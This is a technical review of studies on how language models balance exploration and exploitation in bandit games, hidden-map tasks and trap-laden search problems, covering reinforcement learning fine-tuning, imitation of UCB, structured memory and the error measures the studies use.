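In supervised training, a model learns to predict text that someone else supplies. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn high rewards. The group's version, reinforcement learning fine-tuning, has four steps.

1. The model plays 16 bandits of 50 rounds each, which the software picks from a pool of 512. In each round it writes some reasoning and an action, in at most 256 tokens.
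2. The software plays the action and records the reward, or gives the model a penalty of 5 points if it finds no valid action.
3. For each response, the software adds up the rewards from that round to the end of the game and compares the sum with a baseline. The difference is the response's advantage.
4. The software adjusts the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

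The 2B and 9B models each went through 30,000 updates and then played bandits from outside the pool. The penalty led the models to give only valid actions from early in training, but a penalty of 100 made training unstable.

The sum in step 3 credits the choice to try a new arm with the good rounds that follow, but it also depends heavily on luck. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 1, the sum of 40 later rewards has a standard deviation of about 6, which is larger than the usual gain from trying a new arm one more time. The model therefore needs many games to learn that exploring raises the total reward.

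To keep a few lucky games from changing the model too much, each update maximises a clipped objective:

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A) − 0.05 × D

Here A is the advantage, r is the response's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and clip keeps r between 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose A is 2 and the response had a probability of 10%. Raising the probability to 12% increases the first term from 2 to 2.4, and raising it further doesn't increase the term any more. D measures how far the model has drifted from the original Gemma 2, so the last term discourages large changes overall.

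### What changed in the 2B model

Regret fell for the 2B model with 5, 10 and 20 arms and at all three noise levels. The group also repeated two of the diagnostic measurements.

| Measure, 10 arms | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Arms tried at least once | 40% | about 52% |
| Frequent action chosen, up to 10 repetitions | 70% | 35% |
| Frequent action chosen, all repetitions | 96% | 67% |

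Coverage was lower after 10,000 updates than at the start, and only then began to climb. If training had stopped at 10,000, it would have appeared to make greediness worse. The paper doesn't explain the dip, but the model may have learned to exploit first because a known good arm gives an immediate reward, while the rewards of exploration come later and less reliably.

The final coverage gain of 12 percentage points means the trained model tried about one more of the ten arms. It still left about half of them untried, and the untrained 9B and 27B models tried more than it did. With 20 arms, coverage rose by 13 points.

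In the histories with few repetitions, copying fell by half, and the model mostly shifted to "other" arms, which were neither the most frequent nor the best so far. Choices of these arms rose from 8% to 35%, while greedy choices, which pick the best arm so far, rose only from 22% to 30%. Many of the "other" choices may have been exploration, since about half the arms are still untried after six random rounds. But the category also includes arms the model had already tried with poor results, and the published results don't separate these from untried arms.

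The trained model was also less certain of its choices in general, which would reduce copying even if it had learned nothing about rewards. But regret fell too, so lower certainty can't be the full explanation. Random sampling doesn't explain the higher coverage either, because the group's standard evaluation temperature is 0.

When the history repeated one action many times, the model still usually chose that action. This matters in practice because an agent that has spent 40 of 50 rounds on one arm has such a history. The training may keep the model from repeating one action that often, but it did much less to help the model choose other actions once it has.

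The results for the 9B model are harder to interpret. Schmied and colleagues report in the main text that training lowered its regret, but they note in the appendix that the untrained 9B model did better than the trained one in the same comparison. They suggest that the trained model explored more and that 50 rounds were too few to make up for the reward it lost by exploring. This is plausible, but they report coverage and copying after training only for the 2B model, so readers can't check the explanation against the paper's data.

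Training also helped the 2B model in noughts and crosses. Against a random opponent, its average result rose from 0.15 to 0.75, where a win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. When the prompt no longer listed the legal moves, the trained model averaged only 0.45. Some of its errors without the list therefore came from failing to work out which moves were legal, a problem that none of the three bandit diagnoses covers.

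### Did the knowing-doing gap narrow?

The paper's abstract says that training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But the group measured the gap only in the untrained 27B model and reports trained results only for the 2B and 9B models, so there is no before-and-after comparison of the gap for any model. The group did try LoRA, which uses less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights, on the 9B and 27B models, but it did not improve the models' decisions enough. The published version's conclusion lists less greediness, less copying and better performance as effects of the training, but doesn't mention the gap.

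Some indirect evidence suggests that the trained model made good use of its reasoning. When trained without written reasoning, the 2B model barely matched the untrained model with written reasoning. Doubling the response limit to 512 tokens let the trained 2B model match the trained 9B model.

This shows that reasoning helped, but the model may still have acted against its own conclusions as often as before. Apart from the penalty for invalid answers, the reward depended only on the action, so a response that calculated correctly but then chose the wrong action could, by luck, receive a higher reward than one that followed its own calculation.

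### Trying every arm first

Of the simpler remedies, forcing the model to try every arm helped most. In the first version of the paper, the group reports that this almost closed the gap between the 27B model and UCB.

*Reach or Solve?* (2026) examines whether trained agents improve because they reach more useful situations or because they act better in a given one. The same question applies here. The two are hard to separate because an agent's earlier actions affect what it sees later. In a bandit, the forced start gives the 27B model much the same opening record as UCB. The model's good play from there suggests that its main fault was in gathering information rather than using it.

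However, using the information well was fairly easy. In *When Greedy Wins*, which used similar bandits with five arms, the plain Greedy rule earned 0.91 points per round over 50 rounds, the same as UCB. Over 300 rounds, UCB earned 1.04 and Greedy 1.01, and in a quarter of the games Greedy never chose the best arm during the second half. Gemma could therefore have come close to UCB just by picking the arm with the best average, so the result doesn't show that it would go back to a good arm after an unlucky first try.

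Trying everything is also impractical when there are thousands of options. For agents that write code or use tools, Schmied and colleagues suggest limiting the number of tools available at first.

Another remedy was to add 1 point to the reward during training whenever the model chose an arm it had not yet tried in that game. The best of four arms is expected to average about 1 point more than an untried arm, so on the original reward scale the bonus roughly offsets the immediate loss from exploring. Coverage rose from 50% with ordinary training to 70%, and regret fell further.

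This repair fits its diagnosis better than any other in the study. The higher coverage is unsurprising because the bonus directly rewarded it. The lower regret is more informative because it suggests that the extra arms were worth trying. But the bonus is the same in the last round as in the first, even though by then the model has no time left to use what it learns. *DORA Explorer*, which doesn't train the model, uses a schedule that shifts from exploration early in the game to exploitation later.

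The other remedies had mixed effects. For example, the group found it difficult to get both good coverage and low regret when choices were random in 10% of rounds.

### Imitating UCB worked too

Schmied and colleagues suggested that Gemma's copying came from supervised pretraining, and gave this as one reason to use reinforcement learning. But when they trained Gemma to imitate UCB, which is also supervised training, its regret was about the same as UCB's.

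The demonstrations came from 32,000 games, or 1.6 million choices. One version contained only UCB's actions, and the other also included the written calculation. Training on either version worked, whereas reinforcement learning achieved little without written reasoning.

This weakens the argument that reinforcement learning in particular is the fix. If predicting text inevitably produced copying, more training on text prediction should not have led to such good play. Whether copying works well on the training examples probably matters more. In a ten-armed game, UCB's first ten choices are all different, so a model that copied earlier actions would get the second through tenth wrong.

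The copying could still have come from pretraining, since training on new texts can remove a habit that earlier texts taught. The imitators may also still copy. The group doesn't report the repeated-action test for them, and a good imitator of UCB would rarely see a history full of one bad arm in its own games.

The better argument for reinforcement learning is that it needs no expert demonstrations. UCB can supply unlimited demonstrations for a bandit, but nobody has a comparable rule for fixing software. Schmied and colleagues also expect reinforcement learning to work better than imitation in unfamiliar games, but they did not test this.

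### Giving models the algorithm

Nie, Su and colleagues (2024) had already succeeded with imitation in *EVOLvE*, where they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on UCB's choices. They also tried giving models part of the UCB calculation in the prompt. For each arm, software supplied the average reward and the exploration bonus, so the model only had to add the two numbers and pick the arm with the highest total.

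They compared many combinations of model and method on 16 bandits. A combination's win rate is the percentage of comparisons in which it earned significantly more than the other combination. An unclear difference does not count as a win.

| Method | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw history | 7.6 | 10.5 | 27.7 | 45.5 |
| Summary | 10.5 | 5.3 | 34.8 | 60.0 |
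| Average and bonus supplied | 4.9 | 4.1 | 32.2 | 59.6 |
| Training on UCB's choices, raw history | – | – | 65.6 | – |

UCB had a win rate of 90.6. The supplied numbers did not help the small Gemma models, and they helped the Gemini models no more than a plain summary did. Choi and colleagues later stopped a small Qwen model from locking in by giving it finished UCB scores, but the task had only two options and the model did not have to do the addition. Gemma 2 27B named a finite value as higher than an infinite one, which suggests that even the final comparison can go wrong.

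The prompt did not repair Flash's exploration. Over 1,000 rounds, Flash chose the best arm 16.8% of the time with the supplied numbers and 10.7% with the summary, compared with 65% for UCB.

The supplied numbers helped much more in a film recommendation task, where the best choice depends on the viewer. They raised Flash's win rate from 0 to 46.4 and Pro's from 7.1 to 64.3. Calculating them involves a regression, so the software did a harder part of the work for the models.

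Training gave Flash, the small Gemini model, a higher win rate than any untrained model. The gains also carried over to harder games. After training on easy bandits with five arms, Flash had a win rate of 48.4 on hard ones with 20, compared with 34.0 for the untrained model with a summary. The best format for the training examples depended on the task. For films, the win rate after training was 89.3 when the examples included the averages and bonuses and 28.6 when they didn't. In plain bandits, including them lowered the win rate from 65.6 with the raw history to 28.3.

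### Training can also make a model greedier

*When Greedy Wins* compared imitation and reinforcement learning in Qwen2.5 models and looked at how the trained models played. The models trained on 50-round games, with a summary of each arm in the prompt. The table gives percentages for the 7B model over 64 games of 300 rounds.

| Player | Chose the best arm | Chose the leading arm | Lost the best arm for the second half |
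|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1 | 65.4 | 0.0 |
| Imitation of UCB | 81.3 | 95.5 | 6.2 |
| Reward from the game | 79.8 | 91.7 | 4.7 |
| Reward based on the arm's true average | 81.1 | 95.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for matching UCB | 85.7 | 97.0 | 9.4 |
| UCB | 80.6 | 95.4 | 4.7 |
| Greedy | 71.7 | 98.3 | 25.0 |

Untrained Qwen never permanently abandoned the best arm, but its fault, unlike Gemma's, was that it kept choosing worse arms long after it had evidence against them. All four kinds of training made Qwen greedier, which was mostly an improvement. Reinforcement learning made Gemma 2B try more arms but made Qwen settle sooner, so it seems to push a model towards whatever earns more reward in the training games rather than always reducing greediness.

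The drawback of training was an occasional lock-in, in which the model stopped choosing the best arm. The highest rate was 9.4%, or six games out of 64. The untrained model had no lock-ins, and two equally reliable players would split six to none only about 3% of the time, so that difference is probably real. UCB locked in three times, and its difference from the trained model could easily be chance.

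The model's written reasoning helps explain the lock-ins. After training with a reward for matching UCB, Qwen gave this formula in 98% of its responses:

score = mean + C × √(ln(n + 1) / n)

UCB uses the total number of rounds, t, in the logarithm, but Qwen used n, the number of times that arm has been tried. In UCB, an arm's bonus slowly grows while the player ignores it, so the player eventually tries it again. In Qwen's version, a neglected arm's score never changes.

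Suppose C is 0.5, as in the study, and one arm returned 0 on its only try while another has averaged 0.8 over 49 tries. UCB scores the first arm at about 0.99 and the second at 0.94, so it picks the first arm next. Qwen's formula scores the first arm at 0.42, and that score stays the same however long the game lasts. When the model departed from its formula, it chose greedily more than 86% of the time.

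This greediness comes partly from the reward. UCB itself chooses the leading arm in most rounds, so a model can match it most of the time without learning when to explore. *When Greedy Wins* attributes the greediness to this imbalance, in which the rare exploratory choices have little effect among the many greedy ones.

The experiments also partly answer the question of robustness. A model that learned to imitate UCB on rewards of 0 and 1 made arithmetic errors when rewards were negative, and then often disregarded its own calculations. Imitation thus produced something like a knowing-doing gap in unfamiliar games. The model rewarded for matching UCB stayed reliable, as Schmied and colleagues would expect. But models trained on rewards from the game, as Gemma was, were less reliable in new kinds of bandit. The 3B model did not improve at all when the reward depended on the arm's true average,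 and learned only when UCB was its teacher.

### Repeating the test after a repair

*PaperGuide* runs a knowing-doing test on a trained model, which is the measurement missing for Gemma. The paper starts from the idea that paper-reading agents often work out where to look but then repeat an old search, so it trains small Qwen2.5 models to write a short plan first and follow it.

The model first learns to imitate a larger model's plans and actions. Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers and, separately, the plan. Compared with ordinary supervised training, the full method reduced tool calls by 31% and slightly raised the share of correct answers.

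To see whether the knowing-doing gap had narrowed, the group gave the trained 7B model the same three-armed UCB test as the original.

| Share of decisions | Qwen2.5-7B | PaperGuide-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 13.7% | 16.5% |
| Correct reasoning and correct action | 5.7% | 8.3% |
| Correct action when the reasoning was correct | 41.6% | 50.3% |

The last row supports the claim that the gap narrowed, and the bandit test is very different from the paper-reading tasks the model trained on. The improvement is modest, though, and the 3,200 decisions come from only 64 games, so they are not independent. The result also doesn't show that planning caused the improvement, because the comparison is with the original Qwen model, and any training on structured tool use might have had a similar effect. Testing the model that received ordinary supervised training would help determine whether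 planning was responsible.

The larger problem was the same as before training: the reasoning was still wrong in more than five out of six decisions.

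## Exploration errors and exploitation errors in unknown maps

Unlike most tasks, the bandits that Gemma and Qwen trained on list every option in the prompt. A coding agent may have to find a file before it can consider editing it, and may come across something useful long before it can use it. *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents* (Park, Kim and colleagues, ICML 2026) introduces a game in which agents face both problems, and a rule that judges each move and classifies each bad one as an exploration error, an exploitation error or both.

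### A hidden map with prerequisites

The agent moves up, down, left or right on a grid with some blocked cells. On each cell it learns which directions are open and whether the cell contains a task, but it has to step on a neighbouring cell to see what that cell contains. One of the tasks is the goal. The run ends when the agent completes the goal or has used three times as many moves as there are open cells.

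Many tasks have prerequisites, which can be either all of the tasks in a set or any one of them. If the prerequisites are complete, the agent finishes a task as soon as it steps on it. Otherwise it has to complete the prerequisites elsewhere and come back. When the agent finds a task, it learns the names of the task's prerequisites and of the tasks that depend on it, but not their locations.

Suppose the agent finds task D7UX, which requires 9J7T, and later finds 9J7T six cells away. It completes 9J7T immediately. D7UX is now a pending task, which means the agent knows where it is and only has to walk back to it. The task names are random codes, so the model can't use them to guess what comes next.

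### Which moves count as errors

We can't expect an agent to follow the best route through a map it can't see. When a task is pending, it may be reasonable either to go back and finish it or to explore a little further first. Park and colleagues therefore count as errors only moves that no reasonable strategy would produce. Before each move, they use a rule with four cases to determine the agent's targets, which are the cells worth heading for.

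1. If no task is pending, the targets are the unvisited cells next to visited ones, and the agent must explore.
2. If the goal is pending, it is the only target, and the agent must exploit.
3. If other tasks are pending and no unvisited cells remain, the pending tasks are the targets, and the agent must exploit.
4. If other tasks are pending and unvisited cells remain, both are targets, and the agent may do either.

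A move is an error if it neither reaches a target nor brings the agent closer to any target. Suppose an agent in a row of seven cells, numbered from left to right, steps from cell 4 to cell 5.

| Pending task | Unvisited cell | Targets | Step from 4 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 | No error |
| None | 1 | 1 | Exploration error |
| The goal, at 2 | 7 | 2 | Exploitation error |
| Another task, at 2 | None | 2 | Exploitation error |
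| Another task, at 2 | 7 | 2 and 7 | No error |

In the third row, the agent heads for a cell it has never seen, which would normally be exploration. The move is still an error because the agent could end the game by going the other way.

The last row has a loophole. With a target on each side, every step brings the agent closer to one of them, so it could pace between cells 4 and 5 until its moves ran out. To catch this, the group tracks the no-progress path, which consists of all moves since the agent last entered an unvisited cell or completed a pending task. They give this path a stale score:

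S = c + e + n

Here c is the number of different connections between cells on the path, minus the number of different cells, plus 1. It increases when the agent closes a loop. The term e counts every crossing of the same connection after the second, and n counts every visit to the same cell after the second. When there are several targets, a move that brings the agent closer to one of them is still an error if it raises S.

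Suppose the agent has just completed a task at cell 4, with another task pending at 2 and cell 7 unvisited.

| Move | c | e | n | S | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4 to 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

The agent can reverse a decision once without penalty. The allowance of two crossings per connection comes from mathematical work on exploring unknown graphs, where good methods cross each connection at most twice, once on the way in and once on the way out.

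The rule is lenient. An agent that walks around a block of four visited cells makes an error when it closes the loop, since c becomes 4 − 4 + 1 = 1. A second lap adds only one more error, on its last step. A low error rate therefore means that the agent avoided obvious waste, but it is weak evidence that the agent explored efficiently.

Each of the two errors in the table counts as both an exploration error and an exploitation error, because either kind of move would have been acceptable. The two measures therefore overlap. To calculate the final rates, the group divides exploration errors by the number of moves in cases 1 and 4, and exploitation errors by the number of moves in cases 2, 3 and 4.

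### Why success tracked exploration

Thirteen models played the game. Nine came from the GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 families, three were Claude models, and one was the open model gpt-oss-120b. The maps had four, six or eight tasks and varied in how densely the tasks were packed. Each model played the game 27 times with each of eight prompts. The best models reached the goal every time.

Models with lower exploration error succeeded more often. A straight line fitted to the logarithm of exploration error explains almost all of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947). The same calculation for exploitation error gives an R² of 0.006, which indicates practically no relationship.

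The design of the game makes the first result likely. An agent can't complete a task it hasn't found, so it keeps wandering until it finds the task or runs out of moves, and exploration error largely measures that wandering. In one published example, four models played the same map, which had eight tasks and a limit of 228 moves. Claude Opus 4.6 finished in 102 moves and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 148. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had found seven tasks by move 100 but never found the eighth, even though it could still reach unvisited cells at the end.

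Exploitation errors have fewer chances to ruin a run. They can occur only while a task is pending, and an agent that finds little has few pending tasks. An agent that happens to find every prerequisite first never has to go back. Since the limit is generous, a few wasted steps on the way to a known cell seldom matter. In a separate test described below, GPT-4.1 had an exploitation error of only 0.017 but still failed 17 of 20 runs.

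The exploitation measure may also be noisy. In 96 further runs of GPT-4.1 on maps of a fixed size, exploration error rose on maps that required more exploration, but exploitation error did not clearly vary with how much exploitation a map required. Noise in the measure could partly explain the missing relationship between exploitation error and success.

The correlation identifies the bottleneck in this game, but other tasks can have a different one. In *You Know What I Mean* (2026), agents had to find the item that someone in a conversation was referring to. Among the stronger models, 70% to 92% of failures happened before the search turned up the right item. Once it did, the models chose that item 87% to 91% of the time. *Aegis* (2025) examined agents that use tools in settings such as file systems and medical records, and only 27% to 30% of their failures came from not gathering critical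 information.

Park and colleagues caution against ranking models by their error rates, because the denominator depends on the path the agent takes. Suppose two agents each make five exploration errors, one in 50 moves that allow exploration and the other in 100. Their rates are 0.10 and 0.05, so the slower agent looks more accurate.

The success rate also misses some differences in how models explore. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both solved every map and explored about equally often in the first half of their runs, but Gemini explored more in the second half. In one example, Opus headed for its destination through cells it already knew, although an equally short route led through unvisited ones. The error rule accepts both routes. Taking the unvisited route, as Gemini tends to, collects information without adding steps, which is useful if a task has yet to be found and worthless if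 the goal is already pending.

### Prompts that favour one kind of move

If exploration is what most limits the agent, telling it to explore should help more than telling it to exploit. The group tested this by adding a short strategy instruction to GPT-4.1's prompt.

| Instruction | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.123 | 0.143 | 63% |
| Prioritise exploration | 0.099 | 0.130 | 80% |
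| Prioritise exploitation | 0.152 | 0.129 | 50% |
| Balance the two | 0.104 | 0.149 | 72% |

The exploitation prompt slightly reduced the error it was meant to reduce, but success fell by 13 points.

The exploration prompt also lowered exploitation error, almost as much as the exploitation prompt did, perhaps because wasted moves in case 4 count towards both rates. The improvement in success could be due to chance. If each prompt had 54 runs, as the percentages suggest, the improvement is nine more successes, and a gap that large would occur by chance perhaps one time in twelve.

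### Supplying structured memory

A stronger fix changed the harness so that a simple program added a summary to the prompt after every move. The summary listed the visited cells, the blocked cells, the unvisited cells the agent could reach, the tasks found so far with their prerequisites, and the tasks ready to complete. It contained no new information, since all of it followed from observations already in the agent's history.

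| Model | Success | Exploration error | Exploitation error | Moves per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.0% | 0.297 | 0.160 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with memory | 92.6% | 0.053 | 0.044 | 66.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 51.9% | 0.172 | 0.135 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with memory | 88.9% | 0.030 | 0.071 | 68.0 |

With memory, GPT-4.1 succeeded in 25 of 27 runs, up from 17, and Flash Lite in 24, up from 14. Differences this large would seldom arise by chance. The true drop in moves is probably larger than the averages suggest, because the averages with memory include maps that were too hard for the same model without it.

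GPT-4.1's exploration error without help is 0.297 here and 0.123 in the comparison of prompts, although its success rate is 63% in both. The appendix doesn't explain the difference, but it does mention that every prompt came in two versions, with and without a request to reason. The prompt comparison probably combines the two versions, because success rates of 80%, 72% and 50% are impossible with 27 runs but fit 54. Even so, a simple average doesn't explain the difference, because if one version had an error of 0.297, the other would need a negative error for the average to be 0.123. It is therefore safest to compare numbers only within each table, so we can't tell from these figures how much more exploration error the memory removed than the prompt did.

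Since the summary added no information, the models must have had trouble keeping track of what they had already seen. This is a different fault from a bias against exploring, although both leave cells unvisited. However, the program also did some of the reasoning for the models by working out which unvisited cells were within reach and which tasks were ready. An agent with those two lists only has to choose a destination and move there.

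The group didn't test the parts of the summary separately. If the exploration errors come from failing to keep track of unvisited cells, then a list of those cells alone should remove most of these errors but leave many exploitation errors. Karim and Keon's protein search gives some reason to expect this, since a list of untried variants helped far more in that search than a running summary.

### Restoring the task names

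The group also built four maps around cooking pasta, in two versions. Tasks had names like "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta" in one version and codes in the other. Each model played 20 runs of each version.

GPT-4.1 succeeded in 3 runs with codes and 9 with names, and its exploration error fell from 0.284 to 0.177. Flash Lite succeeded in 5 runs either way. With names, its exploitation error fell from 0.091 to 0.015, but its exploration error rose from 0.181 to 0.241. The paper's text calls this a higher "exploration rate", but the number is an error rate, so the rise doesn't mean the model explored more. The group concludes that names can guide one model's exploration and push another towards short-sighted exploitation, much as arm names affected different models differently in bandits.

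With 20 runs per version, this is only suggestive. Even GPT-4.1's improvement would arise by chance about one time in twelve. It is also unclear why names should help with exploration, since "Tomato Pasta" doesn't indicate where the tomato sauce is. A model may keep track of meaningful names more easily than codes like H2NZ, which would fit the result with structured memory.

### Dividing up the lost reward

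The error rule evaluates moves without measuring how much they hurt the agent's results. Grams and colleagues instead measured the reward that an agent misses and split it into two parts. Their agents move through a grid of rooms or a maze containing balls worth 1 to 10 points, and can collect up to three balls per attempt. The layout stays the same between attempts, and the agent keeps a record of what it has seen.

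After each attempt, a program calculates the optimal exploitation return. This is the highest reward that anyone could collect using only what the agent has found so far. It gives two gaps:

exploration gap = best possible reward − optimal exploitation return

exploitation gap = optimal exploitation return − reward collected

Suppose the best three balls within reach are worth 27 points. The agent could score 19 points with the balls it has found, but it scores 10 on this attempt. The exploration gap is 27 − 19 = 8 and the exploitation gap is 19 − 10 = 9, which add up to a regret of 17. Because the program always makes the best use of what the agent has found, only missing information can cause the exploration gap.

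The table shows results for the last attempt in the grids of rooms, as a share of the best possible reward. The rows don't always add up exactly because of rounding. The last column gives the share of rooms that the agent had visited.

| Agent | Regret | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Rooms visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 54% |
| o1-mini | 0.43 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 88% |
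| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.09 | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.26 | 79% |
| Random moves | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 69% |

GPT-4o and o1-mini had almost the same regret for opposite reasons. GPT-4o collected most of what it knew about but missed much of the map, while o1-mini found nearly everything valuable but left much of it uncollected. GPT-4o visited fewer rooms than an agent that moved at random, although it earned far more.

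The prompt told the agents to explore and gather information, so o1-mini was partly following instructions when it passed up known balls to look into new rooms. The exploitation gap in this experiment combines what an agent gave up by exploring with any plain mistakes, so it doesn't show that o1-mini was bad at exploitation. Separating the two would take a final attempt in which the agent only tries to collect as much as it can.

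The method also needs a program that can find the best route through everything the agent knows, which is possible in a small grid but rarely in real work. The group tried replacing the program with Llama 3.3 70B, but its estimates were unreliable. Llama often failed to exploit well, so the resulting score no longer isolated the agent's exploration.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) accepts that drawback and holds it constant. An agent first explores simulated households and similar environments without a task, and is scored on the share of predefined checkpoints it reaches. The same small model, Qwen3-4B, then carries out the later tasks no matter which agent explored, so differences in success come from what the explorer found. Reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks lowered the share of checkpoints Qwen3-4B itself reached from 28.5% to 18.8%, another sign that training for reward can make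 an agent explore less.

### Testing each skill as a separate job

Harris and Slivkins tested exploration and exploitation separately, so they didn't have to divide up a single run. The version of their study published in August 2026 includes models up to GPT-5.2.

GPT-5 mini read the finished bandit records in the exploitation tests without error, so the harder versions are more informative. In one of them, two numbers appear on a screen in each round, and each button's average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. The record shows the reward from every button in every past round, so the model doesn't need to explore. It has to infer from the record how the numbers affect each button's reward, then choose a button for a new pair of numbers.

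Larger models generally did better, and GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size. Letting GPT-4 run Python code raised its performance above that of GPT-5.2 without code, which suggests that much of GPT-4's difficulty was in doing the calculation. Using code cost about $70 and took more than six hours, compared with a few dollars and under five minutes without it. The improvement also didn't carry over to a version that described the situation in words and had more complicated reward rules, where GPT-4o did worse with code than with any other form of help.

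In another test, the model had to recommend one of 20 films to a new user, based on a record of 200 earlier users. The researchers tried several ways of shortening this record. The table gives the average rating of the recommended film, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Record in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5 nano |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 rounds | 3.46 | 2.73 |
| The 10 most similar users | 3.83 | 3.86 |
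| Averages for 10 groups of users | 2.45 | 2.59 |
| The 5 most similar of 40 group averages | 3.57 | 3.65 |

Simple linear regression scored 4.06, better than every combination. But once software had picked out the relevant users, the small model did as well as the large one, so GPT-5 nano's main weakness was probably finding the useful part of a long record. The third row shows that adding structured memory to an agent can make its decisions worse. The ten group averages left out details that the decision depended on, and both models did worse than with no summary. On the grid, by contrast, a program could list everything that mattered in a few lines.

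The exploration tests start from a huge set of options described in words. The model proposes a short list of candidates, and UCB, a bandit algorithm, then chooses among them for 1,000 rounds. For films, ten candidates from Qwen2.5 earned 672 points and ten from Mistral 7B earned 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. With 19 candidates, Qwen2.5's list earned 678 and Mistral 7B's earned 675, compared with 617 for a list with one random film from each genre.

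In a second test, GPT-4o read a research paper's abstract and proposed titles, and the reward was the similarity to the real title. In the six fields in the main results, five proposals earned an average of 0.68 to 0.83 per round. Five titles of other papers, which software had picked for relevance and variety, earned 0.39 to 0.52.

Harris and Slivkins conclude that language models are useful for exploring large sets of meaningful options. Their results support this if exploring means suggesting good candidates. But a single proposed title already earned a reward of 0.63 to 0.81, and four more added at most 0.10, so most of the reward in that test came from understanding the abstract rather than from trying different titles.

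The test also doesn't measure whether a model returns to an option after a disappointing result, a decision GPT-4 often got wrong in bandits, because UCB makes that decision here. A model could be very good at generating candidates and still settle on one too early when it has to choose among them itself.

Good suggestions also depend on meaningful names. Karim and Keon had scrambled the data so that no model could answer from memory. This left the models that ran out of protein variants to suggest without meaningful names to guide them.

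## Early commitment in search tasks with traps

*Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses games in which the model decides when to give up on an option, unlike in Harris and Slivkins's exploration tests. The games also contain traps, options that look good early and then hardly improve. Park and colleagues' map-based error measure would not count falling for a trap as an error, because an agent can walk to the end of a dead end without wasting a step.

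### A curve, a tree and a set of clauses

In each of the three games, the model has a fixed number of queries. Each query returns a number, and the score is the best number found divided by the best possible. The same query always returns the same number, so bad luck can't steer the model away from the best option, as an unlucky reward could in the bandits where Krishnamurthy and colleagues found suffix failures. Exploring uses up queries, but low results don't reduce the score.

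In the curve game, the model picks a point between 0 and 10 and learns the height of a hidden curve there. The main curve has seven low hills, at most 5 high, and one narrow peak 20 high. The game gets harder as the peak narrows, and by the published formula this one drops to half its height within about 0.08 of its centre.

In the tree game, the model starts at the root and can query any node next to one it has already queried. Six branches leave the root, and each soon divides into five identical chains. Three branches are traps, whose values start at 2 and rise by 1 per step for six steps, then by 1 every four steps. The three good branches start at 1 and rise by 4 per step, reaching the maximum of 45 at the twelfth node. The game gets harder when traps outnumber good branches.

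A trap looks better than a good branch only at the first node, since the second node is worth 3 in a trap and 5 in a good branch. The prompt also states that neighbouring values differ by at most 4, so no branch can climb faster than a good one. A player who checked two nodes per branch and followed the first branch that rose by 4 would reach the maximum within 18 queries.

In the clause game, the model sets 15 variables to true or false and is told how many of 120 hidden conditions, called clauses, the setting meets. Eighty of them are copies of one clause, which requires particular values for four of the variables. A setting that doesn't meet this clause can't score above 0.33 (40 of 120 clauses). Getting three of the four values right adds nothing to the score, and the other 40 clauses involve different variables, so meeting them gives no hint about the four values. A random setting meets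 the repeated clause one time in 16, and each variable added to the clause halves that chance.

The group wrote a baseline of a few lines for each game:

- On the curve, it spends 80% of the queries on points spread across the whole interval, then tries random points close to the best one.
- On the tree, it picks the next node at random, with a preference for nodes below high values.
- On the clauses, it spends half the queries on random settings, then repeatedly changes one variable of the best setting so far.

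### Scores after 36 queries

The table gives average scores over 40 to 100 runs per model and game. The GPT-5 models ran with minimal reasoning effort except in rows marked otherwise.

| Player | Curve | Tree | Clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| GPT-5 mini, reasoning | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
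| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |

On the curve, a run that finds only the tallest low hill scores about 0.24, so GPT-5's average of 0.85 means at least 80% of its runs found the narrow peak, compared with at least 92% for the baseline. For GPT-5 mini with reasoning, the minimum is about half of runs.

On the tree task, GPT-5 scored lower than a player would on average by picking one of the six branches at random and following it for all 36 queries. Half the time, that player picks a good branch and scores 1. Otherwise the player ends at a value of about 15 and scores 0.33, so the average is 0.67. One possible reason for GPT-5's lower score is that comparing only the first node of each branch leads into a trap.

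Reasoning lowered the score in seven of the nine comparisons between a model's plain and reasoning versions. In these games the model can't work out where the peak or the right setting is without querying, so extra thinking can help only by improving how it plans its queries. Similarly, Guiomar and colleagues found that more reasoning in their button task improved the final answers more than the choice of what to test.

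### Would other curves and trees give the same result?

Each column above comes from a single curve, tree or set of clauses, and the curve results depend heavily on which curve was used. On a second curve of the same kind, GPT-5 fell from 0.85 to 0.41, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite rose from 0.36 to 0.83. The harm from reasoning also varied between curves. On the second curve, Qwen3-8B did better with reasoning (0.74 against 0.52), and GPT-5 mini still did worse with it at 36 queries but slightly better at 48.

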